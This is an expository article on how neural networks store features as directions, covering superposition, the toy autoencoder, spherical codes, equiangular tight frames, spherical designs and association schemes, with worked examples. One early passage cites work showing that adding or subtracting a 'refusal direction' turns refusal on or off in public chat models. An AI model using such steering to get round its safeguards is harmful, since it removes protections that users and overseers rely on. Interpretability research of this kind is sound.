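# Classifying the geometry of learned representations with spherical codes, designs and association schemes

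## How networks store features as directions, and what classifying them would mean

A neural network computes its output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each position in a list is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. A layer of d neurons therefore maps every input to a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space. Researchers who reverse-engineer trained networks study how properties of the input are represented in that space, and they sometimes find very regular shapes there, such as triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and circles. Algebraic combinatorics, the branch of mathematics that studies highly symmetric finite arrangements, already had names and tests for such shapes. To judge whether those names are a good way to classify what networks learn, we first need to specify what we are classifying.

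### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, though the term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic paper on which most of this work builds, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. They tentatively favour the third. They are more confident in the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is its strength.

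Researchers link a direction to a meaning with two kinds of experiment, probing and steering. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains both with an unfinished sentence about keys on a table. In probing, researchers measure how far the activation at the last word extends along some direction and check whether a large value predicts a plural subject. In steering, they add a vector to the activation and check whether "are" becomes more likely than "is" as the next word. The same direction can work for both. Levine cites work by Arditi and colleagues on several public chat models, in which one direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off.

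A large language model can have millions of candidate feature directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE rewrites a model's activations as sparse combinations of directions from a large learned dictionary. The largest dictionary had about 34 million directions, one of which responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active per token (a word or piece of a word). In a sample of ten million tokens, about 12 million of the largest dictionary's directions became active at least once and the other 65% never did, so the size of a dictionary is a poor measure of the number of features.

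### Superposition, and why sparse features make it tolerable

A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than d features must let some of their directions overlap, and Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. Overlap causes interference, meaning that reading the strength of one feature also picks up a little of the others. But if every pairwise overlap only has to stay below a small fixed tolerance, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d.

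Sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs, keeps the interference tolerable. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single line, one pointing right and the other left. Each feature independently has value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The first feature is read by keeping the position on the line if it is positive and replacing it with zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU. The second is read the same way after flipping the sign. Both readings are exact unless the two features occur together, in which case they cancel and both readings are zero. This happens with probability p², and each reading is then off by 1, so the expected total squared error is 2p². Storing only one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p, so at p =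 0.01 sharing the line makes the error fifty times smaller. This advantage depends on the ReLU, because the best purely linear reading explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Three directions at 120° to each other in a plane behave much the same way. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. If all three features are equally active, the directions sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this from no features being active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colour. With red, green and blue at 120° in a plane, a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point. If at most two of the three primaries can be active at once, every point has a unique colour, but salmon and white can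 no longer be represented.

### The toy autoencoder

Most of the theory concerns one very small network, which Elhage and colleagues built to show superposition in a setting where they knew the features in advance:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. The experimenters generate it themselves: each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. W is a table of weights with d rows and n columns, where d is smaller than n. Multiplying x by W squeezes the n feature values into d numbers, and column i of W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the same table with rows and columns exchanged, takes the inner product of the squeezed vector with each direction in turn and so produces n numbers again. The bias b adds an adjustable constant to each of them, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Training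 adjusts W and b so that the output x' comes close to x, by making the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

small, where the weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Before the bias and the ReLU, the output for feature i is ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ. The first term is signal and the sum is interference. When features are very sparse, most inputs that contain anything contain a single active feature, and if that feature has value 1 the loss splits into two parts:

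Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first part of the loss shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second part penalises overlap, but only where the overlap plus the bias is positive. Directions that point away from each other add no penalty. A negative bias can remove the penalty for small positive overlaps, but it also weakens the true signal. In Levine's picture of five directions in a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72° apart, so when two neighbouring features are active together, each reads 1.31 instead of 1. Without the ReLU, the network is linear and the loss penalises overlaps of either sign, and representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss.

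### Two matrices, one arrangement

The product WᵀW in the formula is the Gram matrix, the table of all inner products between feature directions. Multiplying in the other order gives the frame operator WWᵀ. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, compare the two on an invented example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors point at 120° to one another in a plane; heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. The columns of W are (½, √3/2, 0), (½, −√3/2, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and the Gram matrix is

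| | rock | paper | scissors | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 1 | −½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| paper | −½ | 1 | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| scissors | −½ | −½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two groups are plain to see as blocks. But the order of the columns is arbitrary, and in a trained network nobody supplies a helpful one. Number the same five features differently and the table becomes

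| | rock | heads | paper | tails | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 1 | 0 | −½ | 0 | −½ |
| heads | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| paper | −½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −½ |
| tails | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| scissors | −½ | 0 | −½ | 0 | 1 |

One can still untangle this by eye with five features, but not with five thousand. The frame operator avoids the problem because it is a sum with one term per feature, WWᵀ = Σᵢ WᵢWᵢᵀ, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. Its top-left entry is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 3/2 under either numbering. The full matrix is 3 × 3, with 3/2, 3/2 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These three numbers are its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. Here they measure crowding as the number of unit vectors per dimension, since three vectors share two dimensions (3/2) and two share the remaining one (2). The Gram matrix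 has the same nonzero eigenvalues, plus two zeros.

Rotating the whole activation space, by contrast, leaves every entry of the Gram matrix unchanged but changes the entries of the frame operator, though not its eigenvalues. The frame operator also loses information that matters. For example, reversing the scissors arrow leaves the frame operator WWᵀ unchanged, but changes the overlap of scissors with rock and paper from −½, which ReLU removes, to +½, which it doesn't. So we can use the frame operator to sort features into groups and measure how crowded each group is, but we also need a group's Gram matrix to identify its shape.

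### Two sources of regular shape

One reason training might produce a symmetric arrangement is that the features are interchangeable. If they are independent, equally sparse and equally important, swapping two of them changes nothing in the data or the loss, and the problem reduces to spreading directions over a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling charges arrange themselves on a sphere. The solutions to that problem are often polyhedra. This account does not determine which feature is at which corner.

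The data can also have a symmetry that the features inherit. For example, language models represent the months as points on a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a pattern in text: how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the argument from cyclic symmetry to symmetry groups in general in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. Each feature on the circle has a specific position, and the order of the features carries information.

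Both sources can operate in the same small network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy autoencoder on twelve features with cyclic correlations, so that each tended to occur together with its neighbours, and varied only the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions formed a circle that matched the correlations. With six to ten, they formed opposed pairs, the arrangement that relies on ReLU to remove interference. With twelve, the directions were all perpendicular and no longer reflected the cycle. In the circular solutions, interference is partly useful signal, because correlated features help reconstruct one another. The interference term in the formula is the same in both regimes, but the reason for the shape is different.

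Ivanov and colleagues make a similar distinction between incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space, and structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related. They give the rock-paper-scissors triangle as a structural case. But three unrelated features of equal frequency and importance, squeezed into a plane, also form an equilateral triangle, so the shape alone doesn't show which kind of interference produced it. The order of the points can sometimes help, but not for a triangle, where all orderings are the same up to rotation and reflection. Seven points on a circle have 360 distinct orderings, so finding the days of the week in calendar order is evidence of inheritance. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, similarly objects that an account that allows any nearly perpendicular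 set of directions doesn't explain why the days come in order.

### Four tests for a taxonomy

Suppose someone hands over a matrix of measured feature directions and asks what kind of arrangement it is. A taxonomy that deserves the name should pass four tests:

- Brevity: it offers a short list of labels.
- Noise: one can decide on a label from a measured matrix, which is never exact.
- Chance: the label separates what training produced from what random directions would show.
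- Behaviour: knowing the label allows one to predict something about what the network does.

Ivanov and colleagues argue that, when the toy autoencoder uses its full capacity, association schemes (ways of sorting all pairs of points into a few kinds of relation, subject to counting rules) give a discrete classification of every shape found in earlier experiments. But those experiments mostly used identical features. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features more or less sparse than the others, the pentagon stretched smoothly before it abruptly changed into a different shape. A taxonomy therefore needs a rule for how far a pentagon can stretch and still count as one. Elhage and colleagues were also wary of the regular shapes, which seemed "too elegant to be true" and quite possibly peculiar to their toy model.

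Handling noise is therefore the harder requirement, because the textbook definitions require exact equality between matrix entries. A graded score can relax this requirement. Storan and colleagues take a table of measured co-occurrences, replace each group of entries that a proposed symmetry would make equal with the group's average, and measure how much of the original variation remains. For 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, symmetry under transposition alone leaves 26 free numbers and accounts for 83.0% of the variation. Adding inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords, leaves 19 free numbers and accounts for 82.2%. The more demanding label loses only 0.8 percentage points, which is a good reason to prefer it. The score has no built-in cut-off below which a label is wrong, so someone has to choose one.

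Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so small overlaps between feature directions don't show that training had an effect. In a released model, the directions are also only estimates. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some components at random values or held them close to a random start. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 on targeted edits to the model, against 0.72. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A Gram matrix computed from directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned may therefore be a poor guide to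 the network's own features, even if it has a regular pattern.

Searching for patterns by eye adds to the difficulty. In a reply to Mendel's essay, one of the researchers who reported the calendar circles recalled looking through about 2,000 clusters of SAE features from Mistral 7B, of which only the days of the week and the months seemed clearly interesting. The remedy in every case is to repeat the measurement on the same number of random directions in the same dimension or, if the claim is about order, on shuffled names. Storan and colleagues shuffled the names of the months, and report an average cosine between predicted and measured positions of 0.96 for the real labels and 0.35 for the shuffled ones.

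The behaviour test is the one that would matter outside geometry. In the toy autoencoder, a label passes it almost automatically. If rock, paper and scissors form a triangle, then activating rock lowers the raw reading of paper by half of rock's strength and leaves heads unchanged, and activating all three equally produces the same output as activating none. A released model has many more layers, and their effect on an overlap has to be tested. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can extract information about the feature, and the highest is an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A shape label presupposes the third level, correct identification of the directions. A prediction about behaviour needs at least the fifth, which requires intervening on a feature and observing the output change along the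 claimed route. This much evidence is needed because, as Levine notes, two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each learned. A label that distinguished two such networks would be useful even if the list of labels were long.

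## Spherical codes, tight frames and spherical designs

A spherical code is a finite set of unit vectors or, equivalently, of points on a sphere. If all of a network's feature directions have length 1, they form a spherical code, and any mathematical term for a kind of spherical code could be used to classify them. Some of these terms are more specific than others. Tight frames can have many different shapes. In an equiangular tight frame, the number of features and the dimension determine the size of every overlap, but no such frame exists for most combinations of the two.

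### Three problems with different answers

The Tammes problem is to place n points on a sphere so that the smallest angle between any two of them is as large as possible. The Thomson problem is to place n equal electric charges on a sphere so that their total energy, the sum of 1/distance over all pairs, is as small as possible. Another problem is to make the largest absolute overlap between any two vectors as small as possible. A vector and its opposite then count as the same, so this problem is about lines through the origin. Fickus and Mixon (2015), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, call its solutions Grassmannian frames.

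These aims have different solutions even for four vectors in a plane. The square is best for both Tammes and Thomson, with 90° between neighbours. But its opposite corners have an absolute overlap of 1, the worst possible value. The best four vectors for absolute overlap point at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, where the largest overlap is 0.707. As points on a circle, these are badly spread because they leave one side empty.

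The toy autoencoder's problem is closer to the Tammes and Thomson problems, because negative overlaps don't increase its loss. *New spherical codes by tuning an annealing solver* (Vahteristo, 2026) recounts Rankin's 1955 results for this case. For up to d+1 points in d dimensions, the regular simplex (the triangle, the tetrahedron and their higher-dimensional counterparts) has the largest possible minimum angle. For n points, where n is between d+2 and 2d, the best minimum angle is 90°, and any n corners of a cross-polytope (the d-dimensional version of the octahedron, with a point at both ends of every axis) achieve it. An autoencoder with zero bias can therefore store up to 2d features without interference if only one is active at a time, but from 2d+1 features some interference is unavoidable.

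The best code can have more than one shape. For five points on an ordinary sphere, every solution of the Tammes problem has two points at the poles and three on the equator, and those three can be placed anywhere there as long as they are at least 90° apart.

### The Welch bound

The largest absolute overlap μ among n unit vectors in d dimensions can never be smaller than the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

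Fickus and Mixon give a short proof. The squares of the n² entries of the Gram matrix add up to at most n + n(n − 1)μ², because the diagonal contributes n and each of the other n(n − 1) entries contributes at most μ². This total also equals the sum of the squares of the frame operator's d eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to n, because each unit vector contributes 1. With that sum fixed, their sum of squares is smallest when they all equal n/d, so the total is at least n²/d. Solving n²/d ≤ n + n(n − 1)μ² for μ gives the bound.

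The proof also shows that equality holds exactly when all the eigenvalues are equal, which makes the vectors a tight frame, and all the absolute overlaps are equal. A set of unit vectors with both properties is an equiangular tight frame (ETF).

For the triangle, n = 3 and d = 2, so the bound is √(1/4) = ½. Each pair of corners has overlap −½, so the triangle is an ETF. For the pentagon, the bound is √(3/8) ≈ 0.612. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart and overlap by 0.309, while the other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.809. The largest absolute overlap is 0.809, well above the bound. The pentagon's frame operator is 5/2 times the identity, so it is tight, and it misses the bound only because its overlaps are unequal in absolute value. The mean of its squared overlaps is exactly 3/8, the square of the bound. For every tight frame of unit vectors, the root mean square of the overlaps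 equals the Welch bound.

In a plane, five lines through a point cannot all be more than 36° apart, so no five unit vectors have a smaller maximum overlap than the pentagon's, which is cos 36° ≈ 0.809. A measured overlap above the Welch bound is therefore not evidence that training packed the features badly, since the bound may be unattainable for that n and d.

### Spherical designs

Tightness is one of a hierarchy of increasingly strong conditions. A set of points on the sphere is a spherical t-design if every polynomial of degree at most t has the same average over the set as over the whole sphere. The strength of a set is the largest such t.

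A polynomial of degree 1 is a constant plus a combination of coordinates. Each coordinate averages to zero over the sphere, so a set is a 1-design exactly when its vectors add up to zero, that is, when it is centred. For degree 2 we also need the averages of the products xᵢxⱼ. Over the sphere, the product of two different coordinates averages to zero. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and are interchangeable, so each averages to 1/d. A 2-design must reproduce these averages, and in matrix form the condition is

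(1/n) WWᵀ = (1/d) I, or WWᵀ = (n/d) I,

which is the definition of a tight frame of unit vectors. A 2-design is therefore the same thing as a centred tight frame. The five-feature example of rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails is centred, but its frame operator has eigenvalues 3/2, 3/2 and 2, so its strength is only 1.

Consider a network whose feature directions are unit vectors. If the directions are centred, activating all features equally gives the same representation as activating none, as with the triangle. If they are tight, the squared overlaps of any one feature with all the others add up to n/d − 1, so every feature has the same total interference before the ReLU.

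Regular polygons climb the ladder quickly. On a circle, every polynomial is a mixture of waves cos kθ and sin kθ, and a wave averages to zero over a regular n-gon unless n divides k. The n-gon therefore has strength n − 1, so the triangle has strength 2 and the pentagon 4. Solids do less well:

- The tetrahedron has strength 2. With corners at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), all divided by √3, the polynomial xyz is positive at every corner, though it averages to zero over the sphere.
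- The cube has strength 3. Opposite corners cancel every term of odd degree, but x⁴ averages to 1/9 over the corners and 1/5 over the sphere.
- The icosahedron has strength 5.

The octahedron also has strength 3, so the number alone doesn't identify a shape.

### How much tightness leaves open

Most tight frames are irregular, so tightness is not a reliable sign of regular geometry, even though triangles, pentagons and cubes are all tight. We can count the degrees of freedom of tight frames.

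Each unit vector in d dimensions has d − 1 free coordinates, so n of them have n(d − 1). The equation WWᵀ = (n/d)I equates two symmetric d × d matrices, which amounts to d(d + 1)/2 conditions. One is automatic, because the diagonal entries of WWᵀ always add up to n. Finally, rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change its shape, and rotations account for d(d − 1)/2 of the remaining parameters. What is left is

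n(d − 1) − [d(d + 1)/2 − 1] − d(d − 1)/2 = (d − 1)(n − d − 1).

A simplex has n = d + 1, so the count is zero and the shape is rigid. Five vectors in a plane have 2 free parameters, and eight vectors in space have 8. The count is valid for typical frames but can fail at special ones, such as those that split into mutually perpendicular groups, where the conditions are no longer independent.

This freedom can be pictured in the plane, where a set of unit vectors is tight exactly when the vectors obtained by doubling their angles sum to zero. Laid end to end, the doubled vectors then form a closed loop of equal rods joined by hinges. A loop of three rods is rigid, but a loop of five can flex in two independent ways. The regular pentagon gives one position of the five-rod loop. Another comes from three vectors pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle and two perpendicular vectors at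 any angle to the triangle. If one of the perpendicular vectors points to a corner of the triangle, two features share a direction, but the frame operator is still 5/2 times the identity.

Requiring the vectors to be centred removes much of this freedom. It adds d conditions, which leaves no free parameters for five vectors in a plane. The regular pentagon is then the only possibility, because the five points, written as complex numbers, must be the solutions of an equation z⁵ = c. For eight vectors in space, the same count leaves five parameters, so equal eigenvalues and directions that sum to zero do not determine the shape formed by eight features in three dimensions.

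Tightness also does little to distinguish learned features from random ones when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because random vectors are then nearly tight. For 10,000 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions, the root mean square overlap is about 0.1000, against 0.0995 for a perfectly tight frame, and the eigenvalues of the frame operator are all within about 20% of n/d. The largest overlap is more informative. It is about 0.5 for these random vectors, and training could produce a set with a smaller one by spreading the vectors out.

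### Codes that are best under every repulsion

A few arrangements solve both the Tammes and Thomson problems. In *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres*, Cohn and Kumar (2006) call a code universally optimal if it has the lowest energy among all codes of the same size and dimension for every completely monotonic potential. Such a potential is a decreasing, convex function of squared distance whose higher derivatives also alternate in sign. Every inverse power of distance qualifies. When the power is very large, the closest pair dominates the energy, so a universally optimal code also solves the Tammes problem.

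Their main theorem gives a simple test. Count the different overlaps that occur between distinct points, and call the number m. If the code is a spherical design of strength at least 2m − 1, it is universally optimal. Some of the codes that pass are familiar, and others come from exceptional lattices, which are regular grids of points in higher dimensions:

| Code | Dimension | Points | Overlaps | Strength |
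|---|---|---|---|---|
| regular n-gon | 2 | n | cos(360°·j/n) | n − 1 |
| simplex | d | d + 1 | −1/d | 2 |
| cross-polytope | d | 2d | −1, 0 | 3 |
| icosahedron | 3 | 12 | −1, ±1/√5 | 5 |
| Schläfli configuration | 6 | 27 | −½, ¼ | 4 |
| E8 roots | 8 | 240 | −1, ±½, 0 | 7 |
| shortest Leech lattice vectors | 24 | 196,560 | −1, ±½, ±¼, 0 | 11 |

The E8 roots are the 112 vectors in eight dimensions with two entries equal to ±1 and the rest zero, and the 128 vectors whose entries are all ±½ with an even number of minus signs, all rescaled to length 1. Four overlaps occur between distinct roots, so the test requires strength 7, which the roots have. The cube fails the test because its corners have three overlaps, −1 and ±⅓, so it would need strength 5 and has only 3. It also isn't the lowest-energy arrangement of eight electric charges on a sphere, so it isn't universally optimal. An arrangement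 that fails the test can still be universally optimal. The 600-cell, a regular solid in four dimensions with 120 corners, fails it too, but Cohn and Kumar proved by a separate argument that it is universally optimal.

The proof for the simplex shows how the test works. It uses the tangent line to the potential at the squared distance between two corners of the simplex. The potential is convex, so it lies on or above this line, and the energy of any code is at least the total computed from the line. Because the line slopes downwards, that total is smallest when the sum of the squared distances between points is largest, which happens when the points are centred. The simplex is centred, and the line touches the potential at its only distance, so no code with the same number of points has lower energy. For codes with more distances, the proof replaces the line with a polynomial that touches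 the potential at each of them, and the design property guarantees that averages of this polynomial over the code equal its averages over the sphere.

If all features in the toy autoencoder have unit length and the same bias, its interference term is also a decreasing, convex function of squared distance, so the argument for the simplex applies. But ReLU makes the term exactly zero beyond some distance, and a completely monotonic function cannot do that unless it is zero everywhere. The term is therefore not completely monotonic, so the general theorem doesn't cover it, and a universally optimal code is not guaranteed to minimise the autoencoder's loss.

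### How rare the symmetric optima are

Universal optimality is rare even in three dimensions, where the only examples are a single point, a pair of opposite points, and the vertices of an equilateral triangle, a regular tetrahedron, a regular octahedron and a regular icosahedron. No arrangement of five points is universally optimal. The only candidate has two points at the poles and three in an equilateral triangle on the equator, but Cohn and Kumar give a potential for which a pyramid with its apex at one pole and its square base in the opposite hemisphere has lower energy.

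Ballinger, Blekherman and colleagues (2008), in *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres*, ran a large computer search to find out whether the short list reflected the methods of proof or a real scarcity. They scattered points at random on a sphere and let them repel each other, under the natural generalisation of electrostatics to d dimensions, until they settled. They repeated this at least 1,000 times for each of the 812 cases with d at least 4 and more than 2d but at most 64 points. They then checked whether the best result in each case was balanced, meaning in equilibrium under every force that depends only on distance, and usually it was not. The search produced 58 balanced codes that nobody had proved universally optimal, and for 56 of these the researchers found a potential under which another code had lower energy. They conjecture that the other two,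 with 40 points in 10 dimensions and 64 points in 14, are universally optimal.

A search of this kind can miss an optimum that random starts almost never reach. The search ran enough trials to be 99.99% likely to find every local minimum that turns up at least 2% of the time. This is good evidence that small, easily reached universal optima are very scarce, but weaker evidence about the rest.

Most of the other minima have no simple description, and Ballinger and colleagues write that beyond 2d points "all structure rapidly vanishes". They measure a code's complexity by its number of parameters, meaning the independent ways it can shift when the force law changes. The best code they found for 44 points in three dimensions has one parameter. It consists of the corners of a cube, the midpoints of its edges and 24 further points, all pushed out onto a sphere. Their best code for 61 points has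 111 parameters, out of 122 coordinates in total.

Where a highly symmetric optimum does exist, simple descent can find it reliably. For 27 points in six dimensions, more than 99.97% of 100 million random starts ended at the Schläfli configuration. The rest ended at four other local minima. One of these appeared just ten times and is the Schläfli configuration with a single point moved to the opposite side of the sphere and the others slightly readjusted. Training a network is also a form of descent, so it is unsurprising that it produces clean triangles and tetrahedra in small cases, but one should not expect an equally symmetric shape for an arbitrary number of features.

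Proofs of optimality are even rarer. Vahteristo counts only 26 cases in which the best known code has been proved to solve the Tammes problem, out of 29,670 with dimension d from 3 to 32 and more than 2d but at most 1,024 points.

### ETFs exist only for special sizes

Equiangular tight frames (ETFs) are scarce for a different reason, because they exist only when the dimension and the number of vectors satisfy certain arithmetic conditions. A real ETF in d dimensions has at most d(d + 1)/2 vectors, so the largest in a plane is the triangle. In three dimensions the limit is six, so eight features cannot form an ETF. The six long diagonals of an icosahedron reach this limit, with every absolute overlap equal to 1/√5. The only other ETFs in three dimensions are the perpendicular axes and the tetrahedron.

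There are further conditions. Leaving aside perpendicular axes, simplices and the case n = 2d, Fickus and Mixon list the requirement that both

√(d(n − 1)/(n − d)) and √((n − d)(n − 1)/d)

are odd whole numbers. The expression on the left is 1 divided by the Welch bound, so the overlaps in such a frame can only be 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. When n = 2d, the dimension has to be odd and 2d − 1 has to be a sum of two squares.

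These conditions come from a link between real ETFs and graphs. To build a graph from a real ETF, we reverse some of the vectors so that all have a positive overlap with one chosen vector, remove that vector, and join two of the remaining vectors by an edge if their overlap is negative. This graph is strongly regular, which means that every vertex has the same number of neighbours, and the number of neighbours two vertices share depends only on whether they are joined. For the icosahedron's diagonals, five vectors remain and the graph is a pentagon. Conversely, a strongly regular graph gives a real ETF exactly when each vertex has twice as many neighbours as two unjoined vertices share. A proof that such a graph doesn't exist therefore rules out the corresponding ETF.

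In dimensions up to 23, only eight of the 1,750 combinations of n and d with 2d < n ≤ d(d + 1)/2 satisfy the conditions. Azarija and Marc have ruled out two of those, 76 vectors in 19 dimensions and 96 in 20. The other six all exist: 16 vectors in 6 dimensions, 28 in 7, 36 in 15, 126 in 21, 176 in 22 and 276 in 23. When Fickus and Mixon updated their tables in 2016, the lowest-dimensional open case with n > 2d was 148 vectors in 37 dimensions.

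The vectors of a maximum-size ETF, together with their negatives, form a spherical 5-design with the fewest possible points. The 12 corners of the icosahedron are an example. Such ETFs exist in 3, 7 and 23 dimensions but not in 47.

Even where an ETF exists, calling it an ETF doesn't specify the signs of the overlaps, which determine what interference ReLU removes. In a simplex, every overlap is negative, so ReLU removes the interference from any single feature. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that in a larger real ETF, at most one vector can have overlaps that are predominantly positive or predominantly negative. Some of the interference is therefore always positive, and the network needs a negative bias to suppress it.

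### Progress in 2026

*The Singer–Zauner gap for equiangular tight frames* (Fickus, Jasper and Mixon, May 2026) proves that no ETF of complex vectors has a size strictly between d² − d + 1 and d². The argument, which came from an internal OpenAI model, imitates the link with graphs. In the real case, once one vector is removed, the overlaps among the others take only two values. In the complex case they lie on a circle, so the squared size of each overlap is a linear function of its real part. The proof then compares the ranks of the two corresponding matrices. The result rules out eight vectors in three dimensions, which previously took a long computer calculation, and 14 and 15 vectors in four dimensions. *New constructions of optimal arrangements of $2d$ lines in $\mathbb{C}^d$* (Glazyrin, 2026) gives new ways to build complex ETFs with n = 2d. Ordinary activations are real numbers, so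 neither result changes which arrangements a standard network can adopt.

*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, August 1, 2026) includes a related advance on sphere packing, the problem of filling space as densely as possible with equal balls. Murtagh reports in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math that keeps your texts from turning to gibberish* that the company's model Astra broke a barrier that had stood for 48 years.

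Most progress on spherical codes still consists of better numerical records. Vahteristo ran one general-purpose solver on all 29,670 cases and improved the best known code in 4,577 of them. Between early August and late September 2026, 53% of the cases in the public table of records improved, mostly by tiny amounts. Other groups have used language models to write search programs, or trained a system by reinforcement learning to build codes one overlap at a time.

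Vahteristo matched the largest overlap in 24 of the codes to an exact algebraic value. Several of these codes contain points with no neighbour at the minimum distance. In a code of 166 points in six dimensions, with a largest overlap of exactly 4/9, 22 points have no such neighbour, so each can move slightly without changing the largest overlap. The largest overlap therefore doesn't fix the code's exact shape, and two measured copies of the code could have different Gram matrices.

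## Association schemes and how to test for one

The largest overlap, the frame operator's eigenvalues and the design strength each reduce a Gram matrix to one or a few numbers, and two different shapes can have the same values for all three. An association scheme retains more, because it sorts the pairs of points into classes and records how pairs from those classes form triangles. According to *Commutative association schemes* (Martin and Tanaka, 2008), Bose and his co-workers introduced the idea for designing statistical experiments. It later became a common framework for studying codes and designs.

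### Sorting pairs and counting triangles

An association scheme sorts all pairs (x, y) of n points into relations R₀, R₁, …, Rₛ, where R₀ contains each point paired with itself. For every i, j and k, each pair (x, y) in Rₖ must have the same number of points z with (x, z) in Rᵢ and (z, y) in Rⱼ. This number is the intersection number pᵢⱼᵏ. In a symmetric scheme, (x, y) and (y, x) belong to the same relation. *Cometric Association Schemes* (Kodalen, 2019) describes the same condition with colours. If we colour the line between two points according to their relation, the number of triangles of each colouring that contain a given line depends only on that line's colour.

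The pentagon has two relations besides R₀, neighbours (R₁) and non-neighbours (R₂). Two neighbours have no common neighbour, and two non-neighbours have exactly one. The other counts also depend only on the relation between the two vertices.

In a network, the intersection numbers describe interference between two features. Suppose that features x and y, in relation Rₖ, are active at strengths a and b, and that every pair in Rᵢ has overlap gᵢ. If a third feature z is in relation Rᵢ to x and Rⱼ to y, its raw reading is a·gᵢ + b·gⱼ, and there are pᵢⱼᵏ such features. In the pentagon, when two neighbours are active at strength 1, their readings are 1.31 each, the opposite corner's is −1.62 and the other two are −0.5 each. Any other pair of neighbours produces the same five readings.

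### Strata

We can write each relation as an adjacency matrix Aᵢ, with a 1 for every pair in the relation and a 0 elsewhere. The triangle condition then becomes AᵢAⱼ = Σₖ pᵢⱼᵏ Aₖ. For the pentagon this gives

A₁² = 2I + A₂, A₁A₂ = A₁ + A₂, A₂² = 2I + A₁.

Multiplying two matrices of the form aI + bA₁ + cA₂ therefore gives another matrix of the same form. Mathematicians call the set of all such combinations the Bose–Mesner algebra of the scheme. In a symmetric scheme these matrices commute, so they have common eigenspaces, the strata. Each matrix in the algebra acts on a stratum as multiplication by a single number. There are always as many strata as relations, counting R₀. The pentagon has three:

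| Stratum | Dimension | A₁ acts as | A₂ acts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₀ (all entries equal) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V₁ (waves cos 72k°, sin 72k°) | 2 | 0.618 | −1.618 |
| V₂ (waves cos 144k°, sin 144k°) | 2 | −1.618 | 0.618 |

The pentagon's Gram matrix is G = I + 0.309A₁ − 0.809A₂. It multiplies vectors in V₁ by 1 + 0.309 × 0.618 + 0.809 × 1.618 = 5/2, and the same calculation gives zero on V₀ and V₂. So G = (5/2)E₁, where Eⱼ is the projector onto Vⱼ.

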